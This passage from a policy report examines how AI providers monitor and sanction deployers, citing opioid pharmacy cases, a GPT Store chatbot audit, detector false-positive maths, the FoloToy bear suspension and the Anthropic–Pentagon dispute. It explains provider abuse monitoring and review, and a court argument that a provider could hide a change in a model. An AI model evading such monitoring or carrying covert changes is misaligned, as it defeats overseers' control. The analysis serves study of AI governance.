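CVS did try an automatic alert in 2019. For trinities and extremely high doses, the software required the pharmacist to call the doctor before dispensing the drugs. There were so many alerts that CVS paused the system and brought it back without the compulsory call. In more than 80 per cent of cases, pharmacists then chose not to call.

The Justice Department treats the number of alerts as a sign of how many dangerous prescriptions CVS was receiving, but the complaint gives no figure for how many of the flagged prescriptions were invalid. Some pharmacists may have skipped the call because they were in a hurry, and others because they had known the patient for years. CVS could have investigated a sample of the alerts to learn which reason was more common.

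### The settlements and the chains' defence

The government accused Walgreens of much the same conduct on a larger scale. In *Walgreens Agrees to Pay Up to $350 Million*, a press release from April 2025, the Justice Department alleges that the chain knowingly filled millions of unlawful prescriptions between 2012 and 2023. Walgreens allegedly rushed its pharmacists, refused to give them its data on doctors and prevented them from warning one another about certain prescribers.

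Walgreens agreed to pay $300 million, a sum based on what it could afford, and will owe another $50 million if it is sold or merges before its 2032 financial year. For seven years it must also ensure its pharmacies have enough staff to follow the law, and keep a system for blocking doctors it knows are writing illegitimate prescriptions. Claims Journal's *CVS Settles Justice Department Case Over Opioid Prescriptions for $315 Million* (2026) reports that CVS settled in October 2026 for that amount. CVS must evaluate suspect doctors, monitor its pharmacies for illegal dispensing and give staff a way to report it. CVS admitted no wrongdoing, and no court found Walgreens liable.

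If the allegations are true, both companies breached a duty that already applied to them. The companies replied that nobody had defined the duty clearly enough. CVS complained of "vague, undefined, and ever-changing standards of practice" (Richer, *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle Justice Department case*, 2026). Walgreens objected to "rules" that it said were in no law or regulation. In January 2025 it sued to overturn the Drug Enforcement Administration's (DEA) dispensing policy, arguing that the agency had skipped the required public consultation (Bloomberg Law, *Walgreen Sues to Set Aside Controlled Substance Pharmacy Policy*, 2025).

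CVS also argued that the government had not shown that doctors wrote more than 9,500 of the prescriptions unlawfully, according to Gavin (2025). This is a serious objection, since a prescription with several red flags can still be valid. The government answers that a pharmacist who ignores red flags breaks the rules of her own profession, whatever the doctor intended.

The complaint about vagueness has some merit. Legal Newsline's *Walmart's new lawsuit a preemptive shot against U.S. over coming opioid litigation* notes that DEA rules gave pharmacists no specific test for refusing a prescription, beyond advice not to fill "doubtful, questionable or suspicious" ones. Idaho's pharmacy board had advised pharmacists not to block every prescription from a doctor arrested on suspicion of drug trafficking. A company that followed this advice everywhere would have had trouble running the blocking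 system that Walgreens must now keep.

But vagueness is a poor excuse in a case like Diamond's. CVS's own 2015 training listed red flags and told pharmacists to refuse a prescription if they could not resolve them. Uncertainty about the law also seems unlikely to stop a company from telling one branch what another had found.

### Patients whom pharmacies turn away

CVS Health complains in *Our response to opioid litigation* that critics accuse it of dispensing both too many opioids and too few. Walmart (2020) said its pharmacists had refused hundreds of thousands of opioid prescriptions they thought could be problematic. The government still pursued the company, which agreed to pay $50 million in August 2026, according to Little Apple Post's *Walmart to pay $50 million for illegally filling unlawful opioid prescriptions* (2026). Walmart's figure shows that refusals were common, but not how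 many of the patients genuinely needed the drugs.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, provides better evidence of harm. In 2016 it advised doctors to avoid raising a patient's daily opioid dose to the equivalent of 90 milligrams of morphine or more, unless they could justify it. When it revised this advice in 2022, it acknowledged that others had applied its thresholds too rigidly and that some insurers and pharmacies had imposed limits of their own. It said this misuse had contributed to untreated pain, severe withdrawal and suicidal behaviour. Most of this also involved decisions by doctors and insurers, so it doesn't show how much harm pharmacists' refusals caused on their own.

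If branches had shared refusals, the woman whose son was taking her morphine could not have gone to another CVS for more. But sharing would also have passed one pharmacist's mistaken refusal of a cancer patient on to other branches. A company that shares warnings therefore needs a quick way to correct them. Licensors should count wrongful refusals as well as wrongful sales, because a licensee that answers only for bad sales will find it safest to turn doubtful customers away.

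### What an AI provider can see

A pharmacy board rarely sees a prescription until long after the patient has taken the drug, whereas an AI provider receives every request that a deployer sends through its API. According to its *Additional usage policies*, Google uses automated systems to scan requests to its Gemini models, and keeps the requests, any accompanying context and the answers for 55 days to help detect abuse. If a project repeatedly looks suspicious, authorised employees may read the flagged material. Google may ask the developer about the use by email, limit or suspend access, or, as a last resort, close the account.

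The context sent with a request can be its most revealing part. Deployers usually include standing instructions with each request, for example telling the model to be a cuddly bear who talks to five-year-olds. The provider can also see when and how much each account uses the model. It can link accounts by their payment details, as Anthropic did to find resale networks.

The provider does not see the finished product or the people who use it. A deployer that asks a model to write a friendly text reminding Ruth that she owes $340 may be a dentist's office or a fraudster, and the request could be identical in both cases. The provider also does not know what happens to the answer. A toymaker's own filter may catch an obscene reply before the child hears it, so a reply that looks alarming in the provider's records may have harmed nobody.

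Some business customers have contracts under which the provider keeps no requests or answers. Software can still scan each request as it arrives, but nobody can read the conversation later, and misuse that develops over several weeks is much harder to spot. Other customers reach the model through a cloud company that runs it for the provider. The provider may then depend on this second intermediary, which has its own interest in keeping customers happy, to keep records and look for abuse.

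*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that it is easier to check who is renting computers for a long training run than who is behind masses of small, automated requests. Reading individual requests also intrudes more on people's privacy. Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models and found that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but the rating assumes a cooperative deployer and users with modest skills.

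At CVS, head office had data on doctors, and the pharmacist could see the patient. Similarly, an AI provider can compare thousands of accounts, while the deployer may know who its users are. To combine this knowledge, the deployer could attach to each request a scrambled code for the user who sent it. The provider could then report that the user behind one code keeps asking for malicious software, and the deployer could look up that person without giving the provider a name. This works only if the deployer has staff with time to read the reports, and it gives no protection against a dishonest deployer.

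### Testing chatbots in OpenAI's store

OpenAI lets users make their own versions of ChatGPT, called custom GPTs, by writing instructions, uploading documents and connecting outside software. Users can publish these in OpenAI's GPT Store after a partly automated review. OpenAI hosts both the chatbots and the models they use, so it can monitor them much more easily than it can monitor most products.

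Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, tested chatbots that had passed this review. They focused on three of OpenAI's rules at the time, which banned chatbots dedicated to romantic companionship, compromising other people's privacy, and academic dishonesty. They searched the store for five words per rule, such as "girlfriend", "hacker" and "homework". They found 821 chatbots and tested 782; the others had no description or failed for technical reasons.

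OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote five direct questions for each chatbot, based on its title and description. A cybersecurity chatbot might be asked how to build a tool that monitors someone's online activity without their consent. GPT-4o then judged the answers against the researchers' more detailed version of OpenAI's rules. A chatbot failed if even one answer broke those rules. To check the judging, one of the researchers labelled 40 answers by hand, and the labels matched GPT-4o's on 39.

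Overall, 459 of the chatbots, or 58.7 per cent, failed. The rate was 98.0 per cent for romantic chatbots, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4 per cent for cybersecurity ones. The researchers deliberately searched for the kinds of chatbot most likely to break the rules, so these figures do not describe the store as a whole. A chatbot that failed by answering one of five leading questions badly may also behave well for most of its users.

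The researchers then put the same questions to ordinary ChatGPT to find out whether the chatbots' makers had caused the failures. They managed to repeat the test for 688 chatbots, of which 382 had failed. The underlying GPT-4 model also failed on the questions for 348 of those 382, or 91 per cent. The results for GPT-4o were almost the same. A popular chatbot for searching and summarising documents wrote a complete university essay on request, though its description did not offer this.

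The makers of the academic chatbots can fairly say that they inherited the problem from ChatGPT. Removing their chatbots would achieve little while ordinary ChatGPT writes the same essays, so OpenAI would have to change the model or narrow the rule to products sold for cheating. This defence is weaker for romantic chatbots because OpenAI's rule concerned a chatbot's purpose. Publishing an artificial girlfriend breached that rule even if ordinary ChatGPT would also flirt when asked.

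The researchers sent OpenAI their evidence. Five days later, OpenAI expressed interest and asked them to report each chatbot on a public form, which the researchers considered unworkable for so many chatbots. Two weeks later, seven of the reported chatbots were no longer in the store, including ones for simulating romantic partners, cheating on academic work and giving teenagers sexual guidance.

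OpenAI could afford to run a test like this on every chatbot before publication and again each month, so cost is not a good reason for such a small response. The model fees for the whole test came to $10.06, just over a cent per chatbot, while five minutes of a human reviewer's time would have cost about $1.25 in wages. The study used models that OpenAI has since replaced, so the failure rates may have changed.

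### When most alarms are false

An automatic test that costs little to run can still do a lot of damage if a provider acts on every result. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 5,000 (0.5 per cent) are violating its policy. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the violating accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest.

The detector correctly flags 4,500 violators. It also flags 1 per cent of the 995,000 honest accounts, which is 9,950. Only 31 per cent of the 14,450 flagged accounts are violators, because there are 199 honest accounts for every violator.

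If the provider automatically suspended every flagged account, it would cut off more than two honest customers for each violator, and some of those customers might have no other way to keep their products running. It could instead set the detector to flag only the clearest cases, or have a person review each flag before suspending anyone. The table below uses assumed figures for these two options to show the trade-off.

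| Response | Violators suspended | Honest accounts suspended | Share of suspensions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend every flagged account | 4,500 | 9,950 | 31% |
| Use a stricter detector that catches 60% of violators and wrongly flags 0.1% of others | 3,000 | 995 | 75% |
| Have a reviewer check each flag from the first detector, confirming 90% of violators and wrongly confirming 5% of others | 4,050 | About 500 | 89% |

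Human review gives the best results here, but it takes time. At 20 minutes per account, 14,450 reviews take about 4,800 hours, or roughly a year's work for three people. If the detector produced that many flags every month, the provider would need about 36 reviewers. An understaffed provider might hurry its reviewers, as CVS allegedly hurried its pharmacists, and the error rate would then be higher than 5 per cent. Some cases are also hard for anyone to judge. Rodriguez and colleagues asked questions indirectly, for example as part of a story, and when three of them labelled a sample of the answers, they agreed little more often than they would have by chance.

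The same detector works much better on a group with more violators. If a fifth of 10,000 accounts were violating the policy, it would flag 1,800 violators and only 80 honest accounts, so 96 per cent of its flags would be correct. This gives the provider a good reason to monitor risky categories most closely, such as chatbots that advertise themselves as girlfriends. But success there does not show that the detector is ready to suspend accounts everywhere.

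The problem gets much worse when violations are very rare. If only ten of the million account holders were trying to make a biological weapon, the detector would flag nine of them along with about 10,000 honest users. The provider could not responsibly ignore those flags or close all the accounts. It could have the model refuse the request immediately, which would delay an honest biologist by a few minutes, and suspend an account only after a specialist has reviewed the case.

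A provider also needs to know how many violators its detector misses. In the original example, it misses 500 among the 985,550 accounts it never flagged. A reviewer who checked 2,000 of those accounts at random would spend about 670 hours and find, on average, one violator. It would take less work for the provider to open a few hundred test accounts, break its own rules on purpose and count how many the detector catches. The weakness of this method is that the provider's staff will tend to think of violations they have already taught the detector to find.

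## Setting sanctions that deter

A provider that catches a licensee breaking its terms has to impose a penalty that outweighs what the licensee gained. Otherwise the licensee has reason to do it again, and its competitors have reason to copy it. In the standard account, which the economist Gary Becker gave in 1968, offenders weigh the gain against a possible punishment, so an enforcer can deter them by making the punishment larger or more likely. Delay weakens deterrence, because a company worries less about a loss six years away than about one due this month.

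### The price of a breach

In its simplest form, breaking a term pays when:

gain > chance of punishment × cost of punishment ÷ (1 + discount rate)^(years of delay)

The discount rate is the return the company could earn on its money in the meantime. Suppose a licensee can gain $2 million now, faces a 20 per cent chance of punishment and uses a discount rate of 10 per cent.

| Punishment | Delay | Expected cost in today's money | Does the breach pay? |
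|---|---|---|---|
| A $5 million fine | 6 years | 0.2 × $5m ÷ 1.1⁶ = $0.56m | Yes |
| Loss of a business worth $20 million | 6 months | 0.2 × $20m ÷ √1.1 = $3.8m | No |
| The same suspension, but the licensee switches supplier and loses only $2 million | 6 months | 0.2 × $2m ÷ √1.1 = $0.38m | Yes |

The fine is two and a half times the gain, but the threat of it is worth only slightly more than a quarter of the gain. To deter the breach despite a six-year delay, the fine would have to be about $17.7 million, or the chance of punishment would have to rise to 71 per cent. That delay is realistic, since the mobile carriers were fined about six years after the press exposed the misuse of location data.

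The last row should worry an AI provider most. Even if the provider caught this licensee every time, the breach would still be slightly profitable, because losing $2 million in six months is equivalent to losing only $1.9 million today. If the chance of punishment is 20 per cent, the suspension must cost the licensee about $10.5 million, slightly more than half the business, to deter the breach.

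The calculation leaves out managers who obey rules because they think they should, and those who overestimate their chances of getting caught. Raising a fine beyond what the company can pay also adds no deterrence, which is why the Justice Department based its settlement with Walgreens on what the chain could afford. And if the breach continues until someone stops it, delay increases the gain as well as reducing the punishment.

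Sanctions deter only breaches. A company that lawfully uses a gap in its licence can't be punished for it, so a larger fine changes nothing. An impostor may face prison if the police find him, but closing his account does little to deter him because he can open another.

### What a British security firm risks

The Security Industry Authority's *Number of people and companies in breach of SIA regulation* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, shows how rarely the regulator prosecutes. In the year to 5 April 2025 the SIA completed 1,274 investigations and referred 45 of them, or 3.5 per cent, to its criminal team. It sent improvement notices to 15 businesses for supplying unlicensed guards and prosecuted one company for that offence. An improvement notice lists the changes a firm must make, and the SIA lifts it once the firm has made them.

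The SIA had 96 businesses under criminal investigation in July 2025, so more prosecutions may have followed. The figures do not include convictions or the usual size of a fine, but a later case gives some idea of the sums. The SIA's *Convicted Cambridge security boss and operative to pay over £5000* describes Paul Thomson, the sole director of a small company, who sent an unlicensed man to lock and unlock a client's premises and respond to its alarms. Both men admitted knowing this was illegal. In April 2026 a court fined Thomson £2,000, and a surcharge and costs brought his bill to £3,500. The company paid £600 in costs, and the unlicensed man paid £1,540 in total.

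Thomson and his company paid £4,100 between them, against a licence fee of £184. That would be an adequate deterrent if punishment were likely. But suppose that one in sixteen firms the SIA catches supplying unlicensed staff pays that much and the rest get a notice, roughly the proportion in the 2024–25 figures. The average penalty would be about £260 per firm caught, and a firm that does not expect to be caught would expect to pay even less. One case is a weak basis for an average, and a court may fine a larger operation much more.

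The SIA's enforcement manager said the case made clear that crime in the industry "does not pay". It evidently did not pay for these two men, but their case is not evidence of how firms that were never caught have fared.

The conviction may hurt Thomson more than the fine, because it could lose him the personal licence he needs as a director. That would make it more like the second row of the table than the first. His company has no licence to lose. The SIA removed 19 businesses from its voluntary approval scheme in 2024–25, but they could keep trading without approval.

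If a firm licenses its guards because of a notice, the public gets what the law was meant to provide without anyone going to court, so a low number of prosecutions is not necessarily a failure.

### OpenAI and the teddy bear

The best-documented case of an AI provider suspending a toymaker involves FoloToy, a Singaporean company, and its $99 stuffed bear, Kumma. The bear ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but owners could choose another model through a web page. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested the bear for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report by the consumer group PIRG.

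In short conversations, Kumma tended to give a little information and then change the subject. When the researchers asked where to find knives, it suggested a kitchen drawer or a block on the counter, and added that an adult should help. It also told them where to find pills, matches and plastic bags.

The bear's safeguards got worse in longer conversations of up to an hour. When a researcher mentioned sexual fetishes, the bear explained several, then introduced explicit themes of its own, including role play between teachers and students. The researchers conceded that a child would be unlikely to use the word that started this. FoloToy's chief executive later made the same point in the company's defence, but it does not explain why a children's toy kept escalating the conversation.

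All of this came from GPT-4o. When the researchers switched the bear to a model from the French company Mistral, it described step by step how to light a match, while warning that matches were for grown-ups. OpenAI could therefore cut off only some of the behaviour that PIRG complained about. Even before OpenAI imposed any sanction, the owner could replace its model with a competitor's.

PIRG published its report on 13 November 2025. The next day it announced that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy "for violating our policies" (CP24, *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended*, 2025). OpenAI cited its ban on endangering or sexualizing minors (Veltman, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn*, 2025). FoloToy had at first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but it stopped selling all its products (Landymore, *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught*).

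FoloToy soon started selling the toys again, after what it called a "full week of rigorous review". In a statement, the company said it had strengthened its filters and safety rules, but it did not name the model behind the toys.

Accounts of that model conflict. In *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, Landymore inferred in late November that the suspension was over, because FoloToy's web page offered two versions of OpenAI's new GPT-5.1. Neither company answered his question about it. On 27 November the news agency AFP found Kumma on sale at the old price, and FoloToy's website said the bear used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by China's ByteDance (Malay Mail (2025)). But at the Consumer Electronics Show a few weeks later, FoloToy's chief executive told AFP that the company had switched to a more advanced OpenAI model (eNCA's *AI toys look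 for bright side after troubled start*). In March 2026 FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1, while OpenAI told PIRG that the company's access remained revoked.

OpenAI's suspension, the halt in sales and Kumma's return within two weeks are confirmed. The evidence for the move to ByteDance's platform comes from FoloToy's website, and the evidence for the return to OpenAI comes from FoloToy's web page and its chief executive. OpenAI has not confirmed restoring access, and its March statement contradicts the idea that FoloToy had an authorised account by then.

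Landymore lists some possible explanations. FoloToy may have been advertising a model it no longer had, which would be a matter for consumer protection law. It may have opened a new account under another name, in which case OpenAI needed better identity checks. Or it may have used one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which even a suspended customer can download. FoloToy could also have bought access through a reseller, and OpenAI would then have seen the reseller's account rather than FoloToy's.

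The bear did improve. PIRG tested it again in December 2025 and found that it no longer explained fetishes or how to light matches (Harding, 2025, *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*). It also cut off inappropriate conversations in PIRG's tests a year later. OpenAI's suspension may have helped, even if it did not keep FoloToy away from OpenAI's models. It is hard to know how much it helped, because FoloToy also faced bad publicity and lost sales that same week.

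OpenAI had trouble finding anyone to suspend in the case of another toymaker, Alilo, a Chinese company that advertised its talking bunny as using GPT-4o mini. When PIRG reported that the bunny discussed sexual topics, OpenAI told Harding that it had no direct relationship with Alilo, had seen no API traffic from the company's domain, and was investigating. The bunny was still giving explicit answers in November 2026, according to Daily Voice.

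### How easily a licensee can switch

A suspended deployer can usually go to another provider or run an open-weight model itself. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

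Being three months behind would hardly matter to a toymaker. Kumma, a talking bear, ran on GPT-4o a year and a half after OpenAI released it, and a toy like that needs good filters most. The lag matters more to a company that sells coding tools to professional programmers, who may leave for a competitor with a better model. To switch models, a deployer also has to rewrite its instructions, test the product again and perhaps rent computers to run the new model. A hospital or bank may insist on approving the replacement, and some customers will not accept a Chinese model.

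These costs would have to be very high to restore the original threat. If the licensee in the table lost a tenth of its $20 million business while switching, it would be back in the last row. Benchmark scores are also a poor guide to how a model behaves with children. A suspension could therefore move a careless toymaker to a model with weaker safeguards, and the original provider would no longer be able to see what happens.

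Suspension is a stronger threat where the provider offers something that competitors do not. A security company that loses its place in OpenAI's Daybreak programme, for example, may not find an equivalent that refuses so few requests. For ordinary access, a provider can deter more by raising the chance of punishment. Raising it from 20 to 80 per cent cuts the loss needed to deter a $2 million breach in six months from $10.5 million to $2.6 million. Catching a breach early also reduces the gain. Provider staff could test toys advertised as using their model, as PIRG did, for little more than the price of the toys.

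Shops can sanction a toymaker whichever AI model its toys use. Ulanoff (2026) reports in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* that Amazon began removing many AI toys in December 2026 and announced strict checks for future ones. A toymaker can't avoid those checks by changing its chatbot. It can still sell from its own website, as FoloToy did, but far fewer parents will come across the toy there.

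### Warnings first

Most breaches are not serious enough to justify putting a company out of business. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that a regulator should normally begin with persuasion and become harsher only if the company fails to respond. They drew this as a pyramid. At the base, where most cases should end, the regulator explains the rule and asks the company to follow it. The next levels are a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of the licence and finally its permanent loss. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

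Punishing every breach wastes effort on companies that would have complied if asked, and it may teach them to hide their mistakes. But a reluctant company listens to persuasion only because it knows that a penalty may follow. A regulator whose only sanction is to close the business will rarely use it for a small breach, and licensees will soon realise this.

The SIA's treatment of its approved contractors looks much like the pyramid. It issued 440 improvement notices to them in 2024–25, about 23 for every business it removed from the scheme. It can also give verbal and written warnings. The approach works only if the regulator records what it has already tried, and the SIA does not always do so. When inspectors find a guard who is not displaying his licence, they first advise him to put it on, and they make no record if he does. Several inspectors could give the same guard the same advice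 without knowing that others already had.

The steps that Anthropic and Google publish range from a warning or an email to closing an account. These cover the bottom and top of the pyramid, but neither company lists a fine in between. Closing an account is also a weaker sanction than revoking a licence, because a developer who loses access to Claude can try Gemini the same day, while a pharmacist who loses her licence cannot lawfully dispense drugs anywhere in the state.

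The published steps also leave the provider a lot of discretion. OpenAI went straight to suspension in the FoloToy case, which was reasonable for a children's toy that talked about sex. But it did not disclose the suspension's terms, so other toymakers could not learn from the case how long such a suspension lasts or what would end it. A company that sees no way to regain access has little reason to cooperate and may well open a new account instead.

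Providers could borrow a middle step from the SIA, which can require an approved contractor to write a plan for fixing a problem and pay for a visit to check that it has done so, usually within six weeks. A provider could let a toymaker keep enough access to repair its product, but not to serve customers, until the product passed an independent test. This would cost the company money and sales without driving it to another supplier. The test fee should depend on the company's size, since an amount Mattel would barely notice could put a two-person start-up out of business. For serious harm, such as help with a biological weapon, the provider should skip the lower steps and suspend access immediately.

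### When the violator is a good customer

Sanctions deter only if the provider is willing to use them, and cutting off a customer means losing income. Losing FoloToy presumably cost OpenAI little. OpenAI also has a partnership with Mattel, the maker of Barbie, announced in June 2025, and Landymore asked whether OpenAI would cut off a company like that if one of its toys caused problems. OpenAI has not yet had to make that choice. It said the first products would be for families and older customers rather than children under 13 (Veltman), and Mattel postponed the first of them in December 2025.

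The deterrence calculation also applies to the provider. Suppose a customer that pays $10 million a year is breaking the policy, and nobody outside the provider knows. Suspending the customer would cost the provider $10 million in the first year. Ignoring the breach would carry a 20 per cent chance of a $30 million scandal in two years, an expected cost of about $5 million in today's money. On these invented figures, the provider does better by ignoring the breach. It does better still by never looking for breaches, because it can then truthfully say that it did not know.

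A scandal about children could cost a large AI company far more than $30 million, and many of its staff would want to act regardless of the cost. OpenAI suspended FoloToy within a day of PIRG's report. But FoloToy was a small customer and its breach was already public, so the case is weak evidence of how a provider would treat a large customer whose breach was still private. A provider can reduce the conflict by keeping the people who decide on suspensions separate from the sales staff, and by requiring any manager who overrules their decision to give a written reason.

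Ayres and Braithwaite worried about regulators that grow too close to the companies they regulate. They proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in its negotiations with companies and the right to bring a case if the regulator would not. PIRG had none of these. It bought the toys, asked OpenAI for comment and received a one-sentence confirmation of the suspension. Four months later it still could not find out which model the bear used.

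A provider could hardly show outsiders all its customers' traffic, which may include medical or commercial secrets, but it could promise to reply within 30 days to anyone who reports a product with good evidence. The provider would say whether the product uses its model and what action it has taken. This would have answered most of the open questions about Kumma.

### What providers disclose

Outsiders can judge whether a provider favours its large customers only if it publishes a record of its enforcement. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores AI developers on how much they disclose about their models and business. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though the two are not strictly comparable because the 2025 edition includes new companies and some changed questions. Companies disclosed especially little about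 how people use their models after release and with what effects, which is where a record of enforcement would be most useful. IBM scored 95, so companies with low scores are at least partly choosing not to disclose more.

The SIA's figures are incomplete, but freedom of information law obliged it to answer the request. It refused some questions because finding the answers would have taken more than 18 hours of staff time. The law does not cover private AI companies, so OpenAI could decline to tell a journalist how many toymakers it had suspended.

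A useful report would count business customers separately, because one spammer with a thousand throwaway accounts would outweigh every toymaker in a single total of closed accounts. It would group business customers by how much they spend and give, for each group, the number of confirmed breaches, the sanctions, the typical time from detection to action, and how many customers won an appeal or got their access back. Readers could then see whether small customers lost access for breaches that led only to a warning for large ones.

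Publicly naming suspended companies would be a stronger sanction than suspension alone. If a toy maker were suspended, for example, parents could avoid its toys, and other providers could ask questions before accepting it as a customer. But a mistaken suspension could ruin an honest firm, so the provider should name a company only after it has had a chance to appeal, unless its product is putting people in danger.

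## Judging which lessons carry over to AI

Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from pharmacies, data sellers and British security firms. AI providers differ from all three in ways that could make the comparison misleading, and some of the differences favour the provider.

### Five differences

An AI provider limits its licensees mostly through contracts, while pharmacies, credit bureaus and guards also answer to statutes. People who never signed the contract can therefore exploit gaps more easily, and a licensee that breaks the terms usually risks only losing its account. Courts may not enforce some of the terms. But a provider can close a gap much faster than a legislature can.

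The provider also judges disputes about its own rules. The companies that McBarnet studied could insist that a court interpret the rule before anyone punished them. A deployer that obeys the letter of a usage policy while defeating its purpose may simply lose its account. This should discourage creative compliance, though nobody has measured how often deployers attempt it. The arrangement can also hurt honest deployers, who have little recourse when the provider makes a mistake.

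Unlike a state pharmacy board, an AI provider earns money from the customers it polices. The closest comparison is with ChoicePoint and the mobile carriers, which sold data and were also supposed to control how it was used. Regulators accused both of reacting too slowly to signs of misuse. Gaps in a licence are probably easier to exploit when the licensor is also the seller. The evidence from data sellers is fairly good, but applying it to AI is inference, because no known case shows how an AI provider treats a large customer that has broken its terms when the breach is not yet public.

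A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses. The Fair Credit Reporting Act has a closed list of permitted purposes, so a debt collector who wants a credit report has to find a purpose on that list. AI usage policies mostly list what is forbidden and allow the rest, so a deployer only has to check that its product isn't forbidden. This makes gaps easier to exploit, as with the talking toys built on OpenAI's models. We can only guess how many other products benefit in the same way.

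A provider can write a closed list of permitted uses for a narrow programme, as OpenAI does when it limits Daybreak users to systems they own or have permission to test, but no provider could list every legitimate use of a general-purpose model. The lessons about drafting exceptions therefore apply more directly to narrow programmes than to ordinary access.

Finally, a provider that hosts its model can cut off a customer faster than any drug or data regulator can. OpenAI suspended FoloToy within a day of PIRG's report, while the FDA took about ten months to follow its inspection of Empower with a warning letter. Fast suspension makes gaps harder to exploit, but by less than these times suggest, because OpenAI acted only after PIRG had tested the bear. A suspended deployer can also switch to an open-weight model, and some customers run even a closed model on systems where the provider can't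 monitor or switch off the model.

### The Pentagon and "all lawful uses"

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, was such a customer. It used special versions of Claude, and Anthropic's only role was to supply them to the department or a main contractor. The terms were looser than Anthropic's public ones and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but they prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls this policy "a purely contractual limit". Once the model was in place, Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down.

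In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company three days to agree, or he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security and compelled it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

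Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning a Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Anthropic emailed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to say that the two sides were "very close".

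The Pentagon wanted to remove the terms rather than get around them, so this dispute was not about a gap or a breach. It raises a broader objection to usage policies, that private companies should not decide what lawful customers may do.

Trump put the objection most bluntly, accusing Anthropic of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, made a more practical argument about reliability, that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". According to the Pentagon, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. A commander can hardly wait for approval during an attack,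 though requiring prior approval may suit a research laboratory.

Anthropic replied that it was describing the limits of its product. It did not think Claude could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. It also argued that AI makes surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

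The objection is weaker against the first limit than against the second, which concerns surveillance. Manufacturers often tell customers what a product cannot safely do, and they usually know more about it than the customer does. The argument for the surveillance limit is partly that the law is inadequate, and Anthropic has no electoral mandate to correct the law.

But "all lawful uses" also has a drawback, because every gap in the law becomes a gap in the licence. Suppose an agency may lawfully buy data on people's addresses and movements from data brokers. A small team of analysts could study a few hundred people with this data, while a model could profile everyone in it. The contract would allow this if no statute forbade it.

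### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on nearly all its claims on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a fair process. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also noted that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

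On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims.

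Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the statutes. The one before Judge Lin concerns an "adversary" that may sabotage a system or "otherwise subvert" it, while the one before the D.C. Circuit includes the word "manipulate". According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilful control, with no need for a bad motive. What mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, saying the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling could turn ordinary licence terms into a security risk.

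The courts also differed over how much control Anthropic had. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not reach a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Both can be true, because Anthropic trains each new version and could in theory hide a change in it. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test every version before using it, and Lin noted that the government had not explained why those tests would miss such a change.

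On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

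### A licensee that can punish its licensor

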